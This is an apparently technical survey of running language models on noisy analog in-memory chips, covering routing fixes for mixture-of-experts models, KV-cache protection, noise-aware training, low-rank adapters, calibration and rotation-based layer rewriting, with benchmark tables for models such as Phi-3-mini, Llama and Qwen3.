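In a mixture-of-experts model, a small error in the router's scores can cause a large error in the output. Suppose the router picks one expert, and the top two score 1.00 and 0.98. An error of 3% in one score can reverse their order, and the block then returns the output of the wrong expert. If the two experts' outputs are equally long but perpendicular, the error is about 141% of the length of the correct output. Weight errors of 10% inside the right expert would change its output by only about 10%.

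The jump is smaller in models that combine several experts. If two experts contribute 60% and 40%, and the router replaces only the weaker one, the error is about 0.4 × √2, or 57% of one expert's output. If the replacement's score was close to the original's, it may also do nearly as well. The harm depends on how specialised the experts are.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ROMER*, simulated four mixture-of-experts models with noise proportional to each weight and rounding in the ADC, at levels fitted to measurements from a real chip. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, noise nearly doubled the variance of the router's scores on average and tripled it in some early layers. The model spread its tokens fairly evenly over the experts on exact hardware, but with noise a few experts handled most of the tokens and many were almost unused.

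Their repair needs no retraining. They run sample text through the model to record how much the router uses each expert, then overwrite the least-used experts with copies of the most-used ones. The chip averages the two copies' outputs. Because the copies have independent errors, averaging halves the noise variance and cuts the typical error by about 29%.

The model loses whatever the overwritten experts had learned, so it matters how many are replaced. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights at a simulated 85 °C, replacing six experts lowered perplexity from 24.9 to 14.1, compared with 10.8 on exact hardware. Perplexity was 21.3 with eight replaced and 23.5 with 16.

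The other part adjusts the router's scores. For each token, it raises the lower half of the scores and reduces the upper half by a fixed fraction, λ, of the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. At the best setting, λ = 0.4, this distance shrinks to a fifth of its original size. Zhou and colleagues intend this to stop the router from being overconfident about scores that noise has inflated. But every score in the upper half falls by the same amount, so the gaps between the leading experts stay the same, and the router will often pick the same ones. The adjustment may help mainly by reducing the total weight of the chosen experts. On its own, it lowered the same model's perplexity from 24.9 to 20.8, a much smaller improvement than copying gave.

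The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-MoE, which has 16 billion weights, at a simulated 80 °C. Weight remapping, the best of the competing methods, rearranges the weights to make them less sensitive to noise but does not change the router.

| Test | Exact hardware | Noisy | Noisy, weight remapping | Noisy, ROMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47.1% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.5% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
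| PIQA | 79.8% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 77.7% |

ROMER recovered a little over 60% of the lost accuracy on each test, and weight remapping recovered just under half. ROMER also made this model about 6% slower and raised its power use by about 6% in a hardware simulator.

The paper's headline result is a 59.8% reduction in OLMoE's perplexity, from 35.3 to 14.2, in a separate test at 85 °C. In the main comparison at 80 °C, perplexity fell from 13.1 to 11.4, a reduction of 13%. Five degrees seem unlikely to explain such a gap, and the smaller figure is probably safer to rely on. Zhou and colleagues report that, despite routing errors, mixture-of-experts models tolerate noise better overall than ordinary models with the same number of active weights.

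### Keys and values on analog arrays

The designs described so far compute the attention products with digital circuits. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and reading it takes time and energy. Some researchers therefore want to put it on analog arrays too, which means programming new devices while the model runs. *ClipFormer* (2024) showed that programming errors in keys and values make vision transformers less accurate, and that limiting the range of the stored numbers recovers about 5 to 13% of accuracy when noise is high.

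Feng, Zhou and colleagues studied the problem in language models in *Selective KV Cache Protection* (2026). When the chip stores a key, it makes a programming error that lasts as long as the entry. In an 8,000-token text, each layer compares the tenth token's key with the queries of almost 8,000 later tokens, and the same error affects every comparison.

Errors in different entries are independent, so they partly cancel when attention is spread out. If a token attends equally to 100 others, averaging reduces the errors in their values tenfold. But if it gives 80% of its attention to one token, it takes in 80% of that token's error. Recent tokens often get this much attention because they carry the local context.

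Models also tend to put a lot of attention on the first token when nothing in the text is relevant, because attention weights must add up to 1. If the first token's score is 6 and 100 other tokens score 0, the softmax gives it 80% of the attention. If an error in its key lowers the score to 4, its share falls to 35%, and the other tokens' combined share rises from 20% to 65%.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep exact digital copies of the first 8 entries and the latest 120, about 1.6% of an 8,000-token text, and leave the rest on analog arrays. They simulated the language models, using noise fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at their default noise level of 0.10.

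| Model | Exact hardware | Noisy cache | Noisy cache with protected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 12.35 | 80.98 | 14.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.42 | 100.78 | 17.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.64 | 15.54 | 10.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.87 | 11.20 | 7.38 |
| OLMo 7B | 16.11 | 17.33 | 16.32 |
| Average of all nine models | 11.06 | 33.91 | 11.95 |

The two smallest models account for much of the average loss. Without them, the noisy average is 17.6, compared with 10.2 on exact hardware. Protecting the cache also remained effective as the text grew. At 512,000 tokens, perplexity was 52.6 with an unprotected cache and 12.0 with a protected one.

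The choice of which entries to protect matters, but perhaps less than the explanation suggests. On Qwen3 8B, protecting 128 randomly chosen entries lowered perplexity from 15.5 to 12.6, about 60% of the possible gain. A random choice would usually miss all of the first eight tokens and nearly all of the recent ones, so damage to other entries must matter too.

On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, Qwen3 8B lost little accuracy at low noise. At a noise level of 0.40, which represents a chip at 100 °C, it solved 42.7% of the problems with an unprotected cache and 80.2% with protected entries. Feng, Zhou and colleagues estimate that protection adds 3% to the energy and 4% to the time. Accuracy reached 84.8% when the model read the whole cache from digital memory while writing its solution, but this adds 16% to the energy.

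These results are also relevant to the query, key and value matrices. The protected copies avoid storage errors but keep any errors from the analog tiles that computed them. Qwen3 8B's perplexity rose by only 0.03, so the default level of noise in those matrices barely affected it. Rahman and Qian found the same matrices to be the most sensitive, but they tested much smaller models, mostly on classification, and used a different noise model.

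## Does noise-aware training work for large language models?

Protecting a few sensitive matrices leaves noise in all the others, so engineers would like to retrain whole language models with noise, as they do with BERT. This works for models with one to four billion weights, but it takes a lot of computation and recovers the least accuracy on tests where the model must write out its reasoning.

Engineers add noise to BERT's weights while fine-tuning it on the one task it will do. A large language model has no single-task step like this, because the same weights have to answer exam questions, do arithmetic and follow instructions. Its developers rarely release the pretraining text, and repeating the pretraining with noise would mean processing trillions of tokens.

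Even for a network like BERT, introducing noise before fine-tuning works better than adding it only during fine-tuning. Büchel and colleagues compared two copies of RoBERTa. One repeated about a fifth of its pretraining with noise before fine-tuning, and the other received noise only during fine-tuning. On simulated phase-change hardware, the copy pretrained with noise averaged 85.2 on the eight GLUE tasks, compared with 86.0 on exact hardware. The other copy averaged 83.3.

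About two thirds of that difference comes from the grammar task, which has only 8,550 training examples and where the scores were 62.5 and 51.7. On MNLI, with 393,000 examples, they were 87.2 and 86.5. A network probably can't learn a task and noise tolerance at the same time from a small data set. On three of the smaller tasks, Büchel and colleagues fine-tuned the noise-pretrained copy without noise, so its robustness there came entirely from pretraining.

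### Training on text the model wrote

Büchel and colleagues replaced the missing training data with text generated by the model itself. Given only the token that opens a text, the model sampled the next token from its predicted probabilities, appended it, and repeated this for 4,096 tokens. They collected 20 billion tokens this way, less than 1% of what the models had originally processed.

They then used distillation to train a noisy copy of the model to match the clean model's probabilities for each next token. Distillation mattered much more than the source of the text. In a trial with one billion tokens of public web text, a copy trained by distillation averaged 67.0% on nine tests. A copy trained to predict the actual next word averaged 58.9%, because it learned to imitate web text instead of the original model. Training on text written by the model gave only slightly better results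 than training on web text, 67.4% against 66.8%.

The forward pass follows the loop described earlier, with these settings:

- The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in its column for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, and 3% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.
- After every update, the training clips each column's outliers. Limits between 2 and 3.5 standard deviations worked best.
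- Inputs have 8 bits, and each layer learns its own input range.
- Outputs also have 8 bits, but every layer shares one setting for the output range, because engineers can't adjust the assumed ADCs layer by layer. The range is full when 12 full-strength inputs meet full-strength weights (14 for Llama).

All the ranges stay fixed once training ends. The input ranges had to start very wide, at 15 to 18 standard deviations, because clipping large inputs early in training kept the models from learning. The fixed output range lowered scores by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

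Training on more text helped up to a point. With simulated noise, Phi-3-mini averaged 63.7% after one billion tokens, 66.0% after 10 billion and 66.3% after 20 billion. The model scored 62.9% without noise-aware training, so the first billion tokens added very little, although only the trained model was evaluated with 8-bit converters. Llama did best after 20 billion tokens. After 40 billion, it was better at arithmetic but worse at factual yes-or-no questions.

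Much less training may not help enough when noise is severe. Yao and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on only 262,144 tokens at their highest noise level. Aligning its attention patterns with those of the clean model lowered its perplexity from 2,330 to 941, which is still too high for the model to be useful.

Training Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 V100 GPUs, and Llama took about 90. The V100 dates from 2017, and eight of the newer A100s train Phi-3-mini as fast as 48 V100s. Engineers train each model once, not once for every chip. But simulating the errors makes each matrix product about three times slower, and the models also need more steps to converge.

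### Clipping helps more than noise

Most of the gain from noise-aware training came from clipping. On simulated phase-change hardware, Phi-3-mini averaged 62.9% without training, 65.4% after training with clipping but no noise, and 66.0% after training with both. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the scores were 60.2%, 69.9% and 72.0%. Rasch and colleagues similarly found that their image classifier achieved about four fifths of its improvement without random noise.

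Clipping removes the outliers, so the remaining weights are stored at higher conductances, where the relative error is smaller. Büchel and colleagues measured a rise in the signal-to-noise ratio of the stored weights from 12.0 to 13.7 decibels in Phi-3-mini and from 11.7 to 14.5 in Llama, which means the relative error of a typical weight fell by about 17% and 28%.

The training noise was also weaker than the noise in the tests. On the curve that Büchel and colleagues fitted to a real chip, the typical error is about 2% of the largest weight for weights near zero and about 8% for weights above half of the range. Other groups train with more noise than they expect from programming the weights, but here stronger training noise lowered the clean score, and Phi-3-mini had its best noisy score when trained with 2% noise. Training with noise proportional to each weight didn't help either, probably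 because small weights have the largest relative errors on the chip.

### Results on nine tests

For the main comparison, Büchel and colleagues simulated the programming errors measured on the 64-tile chip of Le Gallo and colleagues, using ten random error maps per test. The "noise-trained" model in the tables also has 8-bit inputs and outputs, while the noisy original has no converter errors. The "4-bit" model was trained on text generated in the same way, but its weights were rounded to 4 bits during training instead of randomly disturbed.

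Besides the tests introduced earlier, the nine include BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MedQA (medical exams), AGIEval (university entrance and professional exams) and ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. These are the results for Phi-3-mini, in percent:

| Test | Scoring | Original, exact | Original, noisy | Noise-trained, noisy | 4-bit, exact | 4-bit, noisy |
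|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | likelihood | 69.4 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 60.1 |
| BoolQ | likelihood | 78.6 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 68.8 |
| HellaSwag | likelihood | 83.5 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| MedQA | likelihood | 52.9 | 44.9 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| AGIEval | likelihood | 38.1 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | likelihood | 84.6 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 77.9 |
| ARC-Easy | likelihood | 91.1 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
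| ANLI | written, up to 10 tokens | 52.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | written, up to 512 tokens | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 60.1 |
| Average | | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 60.6 |

And for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Test | Original, exact | Original, noisy | Noise-trained, noisy | 4-bit, exact | 4-bit, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.9 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
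| HellaSwag | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| MedQA | 35.1 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| AGIEval | 26.2 | 24.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.7 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 43.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 69.2 | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 59.0 |
| ANLI | 36.1 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| Average | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 37.9 |

Training cut the average loss by about half, from 8.0 to 3.8 points for Phi-3-mini and from 9.8 to 4.6 for Llama. After training, a noisy analog chip performs about as well as a digital chip running the 4-bit model. A different 4-bit method did better than both on exact hardware, scoring 67.6% for Phi-3-mini and 42.4% for Llama, but it recalculates the input range for every token, which adds a lot of overhead on an analog chip.

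Noise-aware training also made scores more consistent across chips. On GSM8K, Phi-3-mini's score varied by 8.1 points between error maps without this training and by 1.0 point with it.

The averages mostly reflect the seven tests scored by likelihood. On those tests, the noise-trained Phi-3-mini lost an average of 3.2 points to noise and converters. It lost 8.6 points on GSM8K, the only test that needs a long written answer. Llama lost an average of 3.6 points on the seven tests and 15.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K loss was about a third of its score on exact hardware.

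Llama's average also doesn't show that the model barely beat guessing on some tests, even on exact hardware. It scored 26.2% on AGIEval, where guessing gives 25.2%, and 65.2% on BoolQ, where guessing gives 62.2%. Guessing would average about 24% over the nine tests, counting the two written ones as zero. By that estimate, the noise-trained Phi-3-mini lost about 8% of its advantage over guessing and Llama about 21%.

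### Why 4-bit training didn't give noise tolerance

Under device noise, the 4-bit Phi-3-mini fell from 65.7% to 60.6%, below the 62.0% of the model without this training. The 4-bit Llama beat its own untrained version by about two points. Büchel and colleagues blame Phi-3-mini's result on the overfitting to rounding errors described earlier. Rounding also barely changed the distribution of Phi-3-mini's weights, and their signal-to-noise ratio rose by less than 0.2 decibels.

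The method that recalculates ranges, which compresses a model after training, did far worse with device noise, although it gave the best 4-bit results on exact hardware. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell to 43.7%. With fixed input ranges, it fell to 28.7%, which is close to guessing.

Training with noise did help models tolerate rounding. When Büchel and colleagues rounded the weights of their noise-trained models to 4 bits, Phi-3-mini scored 66.6% and Llama 41.9%. Both scores were higher than those of the models they had trained for 4 bits.

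### Stronger noise, smaller tiles and drift

Noise-aware training matters more as noise increases. The table gives Phi-3-mini's average over the nine tests. These results come from a separate set of runs and differ slightly from those above.

| Simulated hardware | Original | Noise-trained | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 70.0% | 68.7% | 65.6% |
| Phase-change noise as measured | 62.9% | 66.3% | 60.7% |
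| 1.5 times as strong | 50.1% | 63.2% | 47.3% |
| Twice as strong | 33.6% | 58.1% | 37.4% |
| Noise measured on resistive memory | 59.7% | 65.6% | 58.5% |

At the measured noise strength, the noise-trained model scores only 3.4 points higher than the model without noise training, and part of that advantage disappears on more realistic hardware. In the runs above, all the weights in a layer shared one conductance scaling. When Büchel and colleagues split each matrix into 512 by 512 tiles with separate scaling, an outlier affected only its own tile. The model without noise training then rose to 64.7%, while the noise-trained one stayed at 66.2% because it had few outliers left. The remaining gap was 1.6 points on average and 5.6 on GSM8K. Karfakis and Gupta, who transform the weights without retraining, come within 1.3 points of the noise-trained Phi-3-mini on four likelihood-scored tests and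 within 2.7 points of Llama.

Drift is a bigger problem than programming noise. Büchel and colleagues simulated drift along with programming and read noise for Phi-3-mini on two tests, both scored by likelihood.

| Time since programming | MedQA, original | MedQA, noise-trained | ARC-Challenge, original | ARC-Challenge, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 52.9% | 49.7% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
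| 1 minute | 43.5% | 45.9% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| 1 day | 40.8% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| 1 month | 35.8% | 38.0% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| 1 year | 29.3% | 33.7% | 58.9% | 68.6% |

The noise-trained model lost 16 points on both tests within a year, while BERT lost 0.5 points on GLUE in simulations by Rasch and colleagues. Weaker training noise may explain part of the difference, because Büchel and colleagues chose their noise levels for programming errors alone, while Rasch and colleagues chose theirs for good accuracy over a year. Nobody has reported how drift affects the written answers of these models.

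### Following instructions and solving harder mathematics

Büchel and colleagues ran three more tests that require written answers, on following instructions, mathematics, and refusing harmful requests. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. An answer counts as correct if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

Phi-3-mini got 51.9% of the prompts right on exact hardware, 44.8% with noise and 49.8% with noise after noise-aware training. Llama got 49.5%, 37.7% and 41.6% under the same three conditions. Most of Llama's remaining loss came from the training, since the noise-trained Llama scored 43.8% with exact weights.

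The mathematics test used MATH-500. The model wrote up to 256 answers per problem, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and a separate reward model scored the reasoning in each one. The final answer was either the highest-scoring one or the winner of a vote weighted by the scores, whichever worked better for the model being tested.

| | Phi-3-mini, one answer | Phi-3-mini, 256 answers | Llama, one answer | Llama, 256 answers |
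|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exact | 35.2% | 56.8% | 25.9% | 46.6% |
| Original, noisy | 18.3% | 41.4% | 8.1% | 30.4% |
| Noise-trained, noisy | 27.5% | 49.5% | 14.7% | 39.1% |
| 4-bit, exact | 28.3% | 47.7% | 13.4% | 34.3% |
| 4-bit, noisy | 22.0% | 42.0% | 9.4% | 28.6% |

The headline gain of up to 4.74 points over 4-bit models comes from comparing the noise-trained Llama on noisy hardware with the 4-bit Llama on exact hardware, with 256 answers each. The same comparison for Phi-3-mini gives a gain of 1.8 points. If the 4-bit Llama also runs on noisy hardware, the noise-trained Llama's gain is 10.5 points.

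Sampling more answers did not remove the damage from noise. With 256 answers, the noise-trained models were still more than seven points behind the originals on exact hardware. Compared with sampling one answer, Phi-3-mini's gap hardly changed, while Llama's shrank by 3.6 points.

Extra answers take less energy on an efficient chip, however. With four answers and weighted voting, the noisy Phi-3-mini scored 38.3%, slightly more than the original model scored with one answer on exact hardware. Büchel and colleagues estimate that an analog system would be 3.6 times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor at its theoretical limit, so four answers on the analog system would use about as much energy as one on the graphics processor. This comparison leaves out the reward model's energy, but it also assumes an efficiency that real graphics processors don't reach.

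### Training only small added matrices

Low-rank adapters reduce the cost of training by leaving the pretrained weights alone. Engineers add the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix W and train only those two:

output = (W + noise) x + A B x

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. The analog tiles store W once, and exact digital circuits compute the adapter's part. The adapter can only make the model less sensitive to noise on average. It can't cancel the errors of a particular chip, because it has too few weights to copy millions of independent errors and training uses fresh noise in every batch.

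For a small model, training only low-rank adapters works about as well as retraining the whole network. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* compared the two methods on MobileBERT, a compact BERT with 25 million weights, using a task that involves finding answers in a passage. After a simulated year of drift, the F1 score was 86.6 with full retraining and 86.5 with adapters. The adapters had only 1.6 million trainable weights, but training them still took 33 gigabytes of memory, compared with 38 for full retraining, because most of the memory goes to simulating the hardware.

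With Llama 3.1 8B, adapters recovered on average a little over half of the accuracy lost to noise. The researchers trained the adapters on general instructions with 6.7% noise, then tested the model at the same noise level on nine multiple-choice tests. It averaged 75.2% on exact hardware, 39.8% with noise, and 59.7% with noise and adapters. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the adapters raised the score only from 51.8% to 55.8%, compared with 73.9% on exact hardware. These simulations left out the converters.

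*Hardware-aware Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes HaLoRA, a method for chips that combine two kinds of memory. Resistive memory holds the pretrained weights, which become noisy, and SRAM holds the adapters and computes with them exactly. In Llama 3.2 1B, 1,236 million weights are noisy and 1.9 million are exact.

HaLoRA trains adapters while adding fresh noise to the pretrained weights, and it also applies a penalty. The penalty comes from a bound on how far adapters trained with noise can end up from adapters trained without it. The bound doesn't depend on any particular draw of the noise, so minimising it shouldn't tie the adapters to one error map.

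They tested HaLoRA on six sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with peak-scaled noise at levels up to 0.02. They estimated this noise at 10% to 19% of an average weight for Llama 3.2 1B. At 0.02, ordinary adapters on that model lost 21.7 points on average, while HaLoRA scored 63.1, 22.7 points higher than ordinary adapters under the same noise. These figures imply that HaLoRA with noise roughly matched ordinary adapters without it. With ordinary adapters, the larger Llama 3.2 3B lost less, at 15.8 points.

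The full recovery with HaLoRA and the partial recovery of Llama 3.1 8B come from different kinds of tests. HaLoRA's adapters were trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, as BERT is in fine-tuning, and the noise was weaker. The Llama 3.1 adapters were trained on general instructions and then evaluated on nine tests they had not been trained for.

### Reasoning models

No published study seems to have trained a reasoning model with simulated device noise and then tested its long answers, although new papers on training for analog hardware appear often. Two experiments come close.

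In the first, the researchers who trained the Llama 3.1 adapters also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through GSM8K problems. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the others on correctness and format. At 6.7% noise, nearly all the answers were equally bad, so the scores gave no useful signal and the researchers lowered the noise to 3%.

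Without training, the model solved 67.6% of the problems on exact hardware and 38.0% with noise. After training, it solved 85.1% and 70.7%. The gap between exact and noisy hardware shrank from about 30 points to about 14, and the model with noise-aware training solved more problems under noise than the untrained model did on exact hardware. But the training texts were limited to 1,024 tokens, and school mathematics needs far less reasoning than the problems that reasoning models are built for.

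In the second, *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5 7B on a large collection of written reasoning. They put the adapters on analog arrays as well, but a device with only 20 or 100 distinguishable states can't store a tiny update, so their method collects small updates in digital memory until they add up to a full step. When they left this out while training Llama 3 8B to answer questions, its F1 score fell from 47.8 to 35.5, even with exact inputs.

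The simulation included coarse, noisy inputs and coarse programming, but no random errors in the pretrained weights. With 100 states, 4-bit inputs and 2% input noise, the Qwen model's loss on unseen reasoning text was 0.736, compared with 0.682 for digital training. Rescaling the largest inputs lowered the analog loss to 0.721. Li and colleagues measured only this loss and did not have the model solve any problems.

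## How much robustness can be gained without retraining?

Noise-aware training of a language model takes days on dozens of GPUs, and engineers have to repeat it for every new model. With post-hoc methods, which need no retraining, they can program and calibrate the chip more carefully, rewrite each layer in an equivalent form that noise disturbs less, or store each weight several times. Rewriting the layers has recovered the most accuracy in language models so far. On multiple-choice tests it nearly matches noise-aware training, though only in simulation.

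### Better programming and calibration

Chips that use four devices per weight can split the weight between them in many ways. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks*, write the stored weight as

weight = F × (G⁺ − G⁻) + (g⁺ − g⁻)

Here G⁺ and G⁻ are the conductances of the major pair, g⁺ and g⁻ are the conductances of the minor pair, and F sets how much more the major pair counts. The chip can apply F by sending longer pulses to the major pair. An obvious approach is to put nearly all of the weight in the major pair and use the minor pair to correct the error.

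Mackin and colleagues searched for better recipes by computer. Choosing four conductances for each of BERT's 53 million distinct weights would mean about 212 million settings, so they chose them for only six weight sizes and interpolated between those. This left 26 numbers to optimise, including F and the overall scale. The search scored each recipe by the simulated weight errors at several times after programming, without running the network.

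The best recipes set F to 2, put the whole weight in the minor pair whenever it fitted, and used the major pair only for larger weights. This is nearly the opposite of the obvious recipe, and it works better because F also multiplies the major pair's errors. According to the fitted curve for phase-change devices, a device set to 20 µS typically has an error of about 1.1 µS. A major device could represent the same weight at 10 µS with an error of about 0.9 µS, but doubling raises that error to about 1.7 µS.

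In the worked example, the optimised recipe cut weight errors by about 39% just after programming and by about 17% after a month. By the quadratic rule for small errors, the added loss would be about 37% of its former size at first and about 69% after a month. Careful programming helps most soon after the weights are written, because nobody can predict exactly how fast a given device will drift.

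They then simulated an LSTM that predicts words, the image classifier ResNet-32, and BERT on MNLI, with 25 runs for each. Noise-aware training alone didn't keep accuracy at the clean level as the devices drifted, but adding the optimised recipe brought it closer. Most of these networks had already gone through noise-aware training, so the results are better evidence of what good programming adds to that training than of what it can do alone.

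The recipe needs twice as many devices as a single pair per weight, but engineers compute it only once for each combination of network and device type, and it then works on every chip. Optimising the recipe can also change which device performs best. When each weight was split evenly between the pairs, a phase-change device with a wider range and less average drift outperformed another, but with optimised recipes the other device did better on all three networks.

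Better programming circuits can also reduce the error made when weights are written. Antolini, Lico and colleagues (2026), in *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells*, accumulate readings while checking each phase-change cell against its target. On a real chip, they reached a precision equivalent to 10.55 bits for 512 by 512 products. Simulations by Karfakis and Gupta reached only about 4 bits, but that figure also includes a day of drift, which precise programming can't prevent.

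Calibration adjusts the settings around the weights. Lammie, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training*, tune two of them by passing sample inputs through the network:

- The input range of each tile. They set it at a chosen percentile of the sampled inputs, which clips the rare large ones and represents the rest more finely.
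- The conductance range of each column. If a column's current would overload the ADC, they lower all the conductances in that column by the same factor.

They simulated RoBERTa on the eight GLUE tasks, an hour after programming. Calibration raised the average score from 76.3 to 81.6, recovering a little over half of the loss relative to the 85.9 that the same weights score on exact hardware. Learning both ranges during training gave a score only 0.1 points higher, and calibrating those learned ranges added another 0.9 points.

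These networks had all been fine-tuned with noise, so the method replaces only part of noise-aware training. But with it, engineers don't need to know the details of the chip during training. They can also repeat the input calibration as the chip ages, without rewriting any devices.

### Rewriting a layer without changing its result

Karfakis and Gupta start from the fact that a tile's error depends on the numbers it stores, and that many different sets of numbers can compute the same layer. For any vector μ and any orthogonal matrices R_in and R_out,

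W x = R_outᵀ [ (R_out W R_inᵀ) (R_in (x − μ)) ] + W μ

The tile stores the rotated matrix R_out W R_inᵀ. Digital circuits subtract μ from the input and rotate the result before it reaches the tile, then reverse the output rotation and add the precomputed Wμ. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and its transpose (written ᵀ) reverses the change, so the rotations cancel and leave W(x − μ) + Wμ = Wx.

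The rotations reduce noise by spreading out large weights. Suppose one input feeds four outputs with the weights (8, 0, 0, 0), which form a column of W. One suitable rotation is

```
          | 1  1  1  1 |
R = 1/2 × | 1 -1  1 -1 |
          | 1  1 -1 -1 |
          | 1 -1 -1  1 |
```

Multiplying the column by R gives (4, 4, 4, 4). The column's length is still 8, but its largest weight has halved from 8 to 4. If the noise is 2% of the largest weight, the typical error on each weight falls from 0.16 to 0.08. When the input is 1, the tile returns about (4, 4, 4, 4), and multiplying by Rᵀ recovers about (8, 0, 0, 0). The typical error stays at the lower level after this step, because rotating independent errors of equal typical size doesn't change that size.

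R is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so it spreads a single large value as evenly as possible. It can also concentrate even values, turning (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), but real weight matrices benefit because they contain outliers. The two rotations together cut the median ratio of the largest weight to the root-mean-square weight by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen3 1.7B and 2.5 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With peak-scaled noise, the error in a tile's output falls by the same factor. The output rotation also evens out the outputs, so the ADC can use a narrower range and round more finely.

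Subtracting μ, the average input, removes a calculation that is the same for every input and that the tile would otherwise repeat with its weight errors. This matters for models such as Qwen3 1.7B, whose inputs share a large common component. In ViT-B/16 that component makes up only 8% of the squared size of a typical layer's input, and subtracting μ hardly changes accuracy once the rotations are in place.

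### Limits on the rotations

Errors shared by all outputs need special care because reversing the rotation can concentrate them in one output. In the simulated resistive-memory arrays, each weight is stored relative to a reference, and the array subtracts the reference current from every output. An error in the reference therefore shifts every output by the same amount e. Reversing the example rotation turns the shift (e, e, e, e) into (2e, 0, 0, 0). With a block of 256 outputs, one output would be off by 16e.

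Karfakis and Gupta therefore use regular Hadamard matrices for most output rotations. Each row sums to 1, so a shift that is equal across all outputs remains equal after the rotation. In one simulation with a fixed reference, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7% with regular matrices and 0.0% with plain ones.

Rotations of the input have to stay within a tile. When a layer is wider than one tile, each tile's ADCs round their own partial sums before digital circuits add them. A rotation within a tile leaves every partial sum unchanged, but a rotation across tiles can make them larger. Suppose two tiles receive one input each, with inputs (8, 0) and weights (0, 1), so both partial sums are 0. A rotation that mixes the two inputs makes them about (5.7, 5.7) and the weights about (0.7, −0.7), so the partial sums become 4 and −4. Their exact total is still 0, but each ADC now rounds a large number, and the two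 rounding errors don't cancel. With 4-bit ADCs, rotations across tiles raised the rounding error in the second feed-forward matrices by 24% in Phi-3-mini and 62% in Llama 3.2 1B, and up to twelvefold in single layers.

### Why digital compression methods can make noise worse

Digital chips have no device noise, so methods that compress models for them can freely enlarge some weights. SmoothQuant, for example, divides a large input by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. If the inputs are (40, 1, 1, 1) and the weights are all 0.5, dividing the first input by 10 gives (4, 1, 1, 1), which an 8-bit converter can represent ten times as finely, and the first weight becomes 5.

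On an analog tile, that weight now sets the scale for all the others, so peak-scaled noise on each of them grows tenfold. The tile's output error changes little when the first input is 40, because the smaller input offsets the larger errors, but it grows about tenfold whenever the first input is small. Karfakis and Gupta tested two digital methods of this kind on vision models in simulation, and both collapsed in most settings.

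Rescaling can still help when the main errors come from the inputs. Li and colleagues simulated noisy inputs and outputs but no random errors in the pretrained weights. Rescaling raised Llama 3 8B's question-answering score from 24.5 to 42.0, and splitting the channels with the largest inputs raised it to 43.6. Moving outliers into the weights therefore makes more sense when the converters cause more of the error than the memory devices do.

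### Results on language models

Karfakis and Gupta simulated 512 by 512 tiles a day after programming, with 8-bit DACs and one weight scale and one ADC range per tile. With 6-bit ADCs and resistive memory, the 14-billion-weight model Phi-4 scored 27.0% unmodified and 72.2% after the rewriting, compared with 74.4% on exact hardware. The rewriting raised ViT-B/16's score from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with about 84.5% on exact hardware.

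The table gives their results with cheaper 4-bit ADCs, averaged over MMLU, HellaSwag and the two ARC tests. QuaRot is a digital compression method that also uses rotations, but ignores tile boundaries and doesn't centre the inputs. The last column shows how much the rewritten model kept of its advantage over guessing, taking guessing as 25%.

| Model (weights) | Exact hardware | Unmodified | QuaRot | Rewritten | Advantage over guessing kept |
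|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion) | 50.1% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 42.0% | 68% |
| Qwen3 1.7B (1.7 billion) | 59.0% | 23.7% | 29.6% | 48.2% | 68% |
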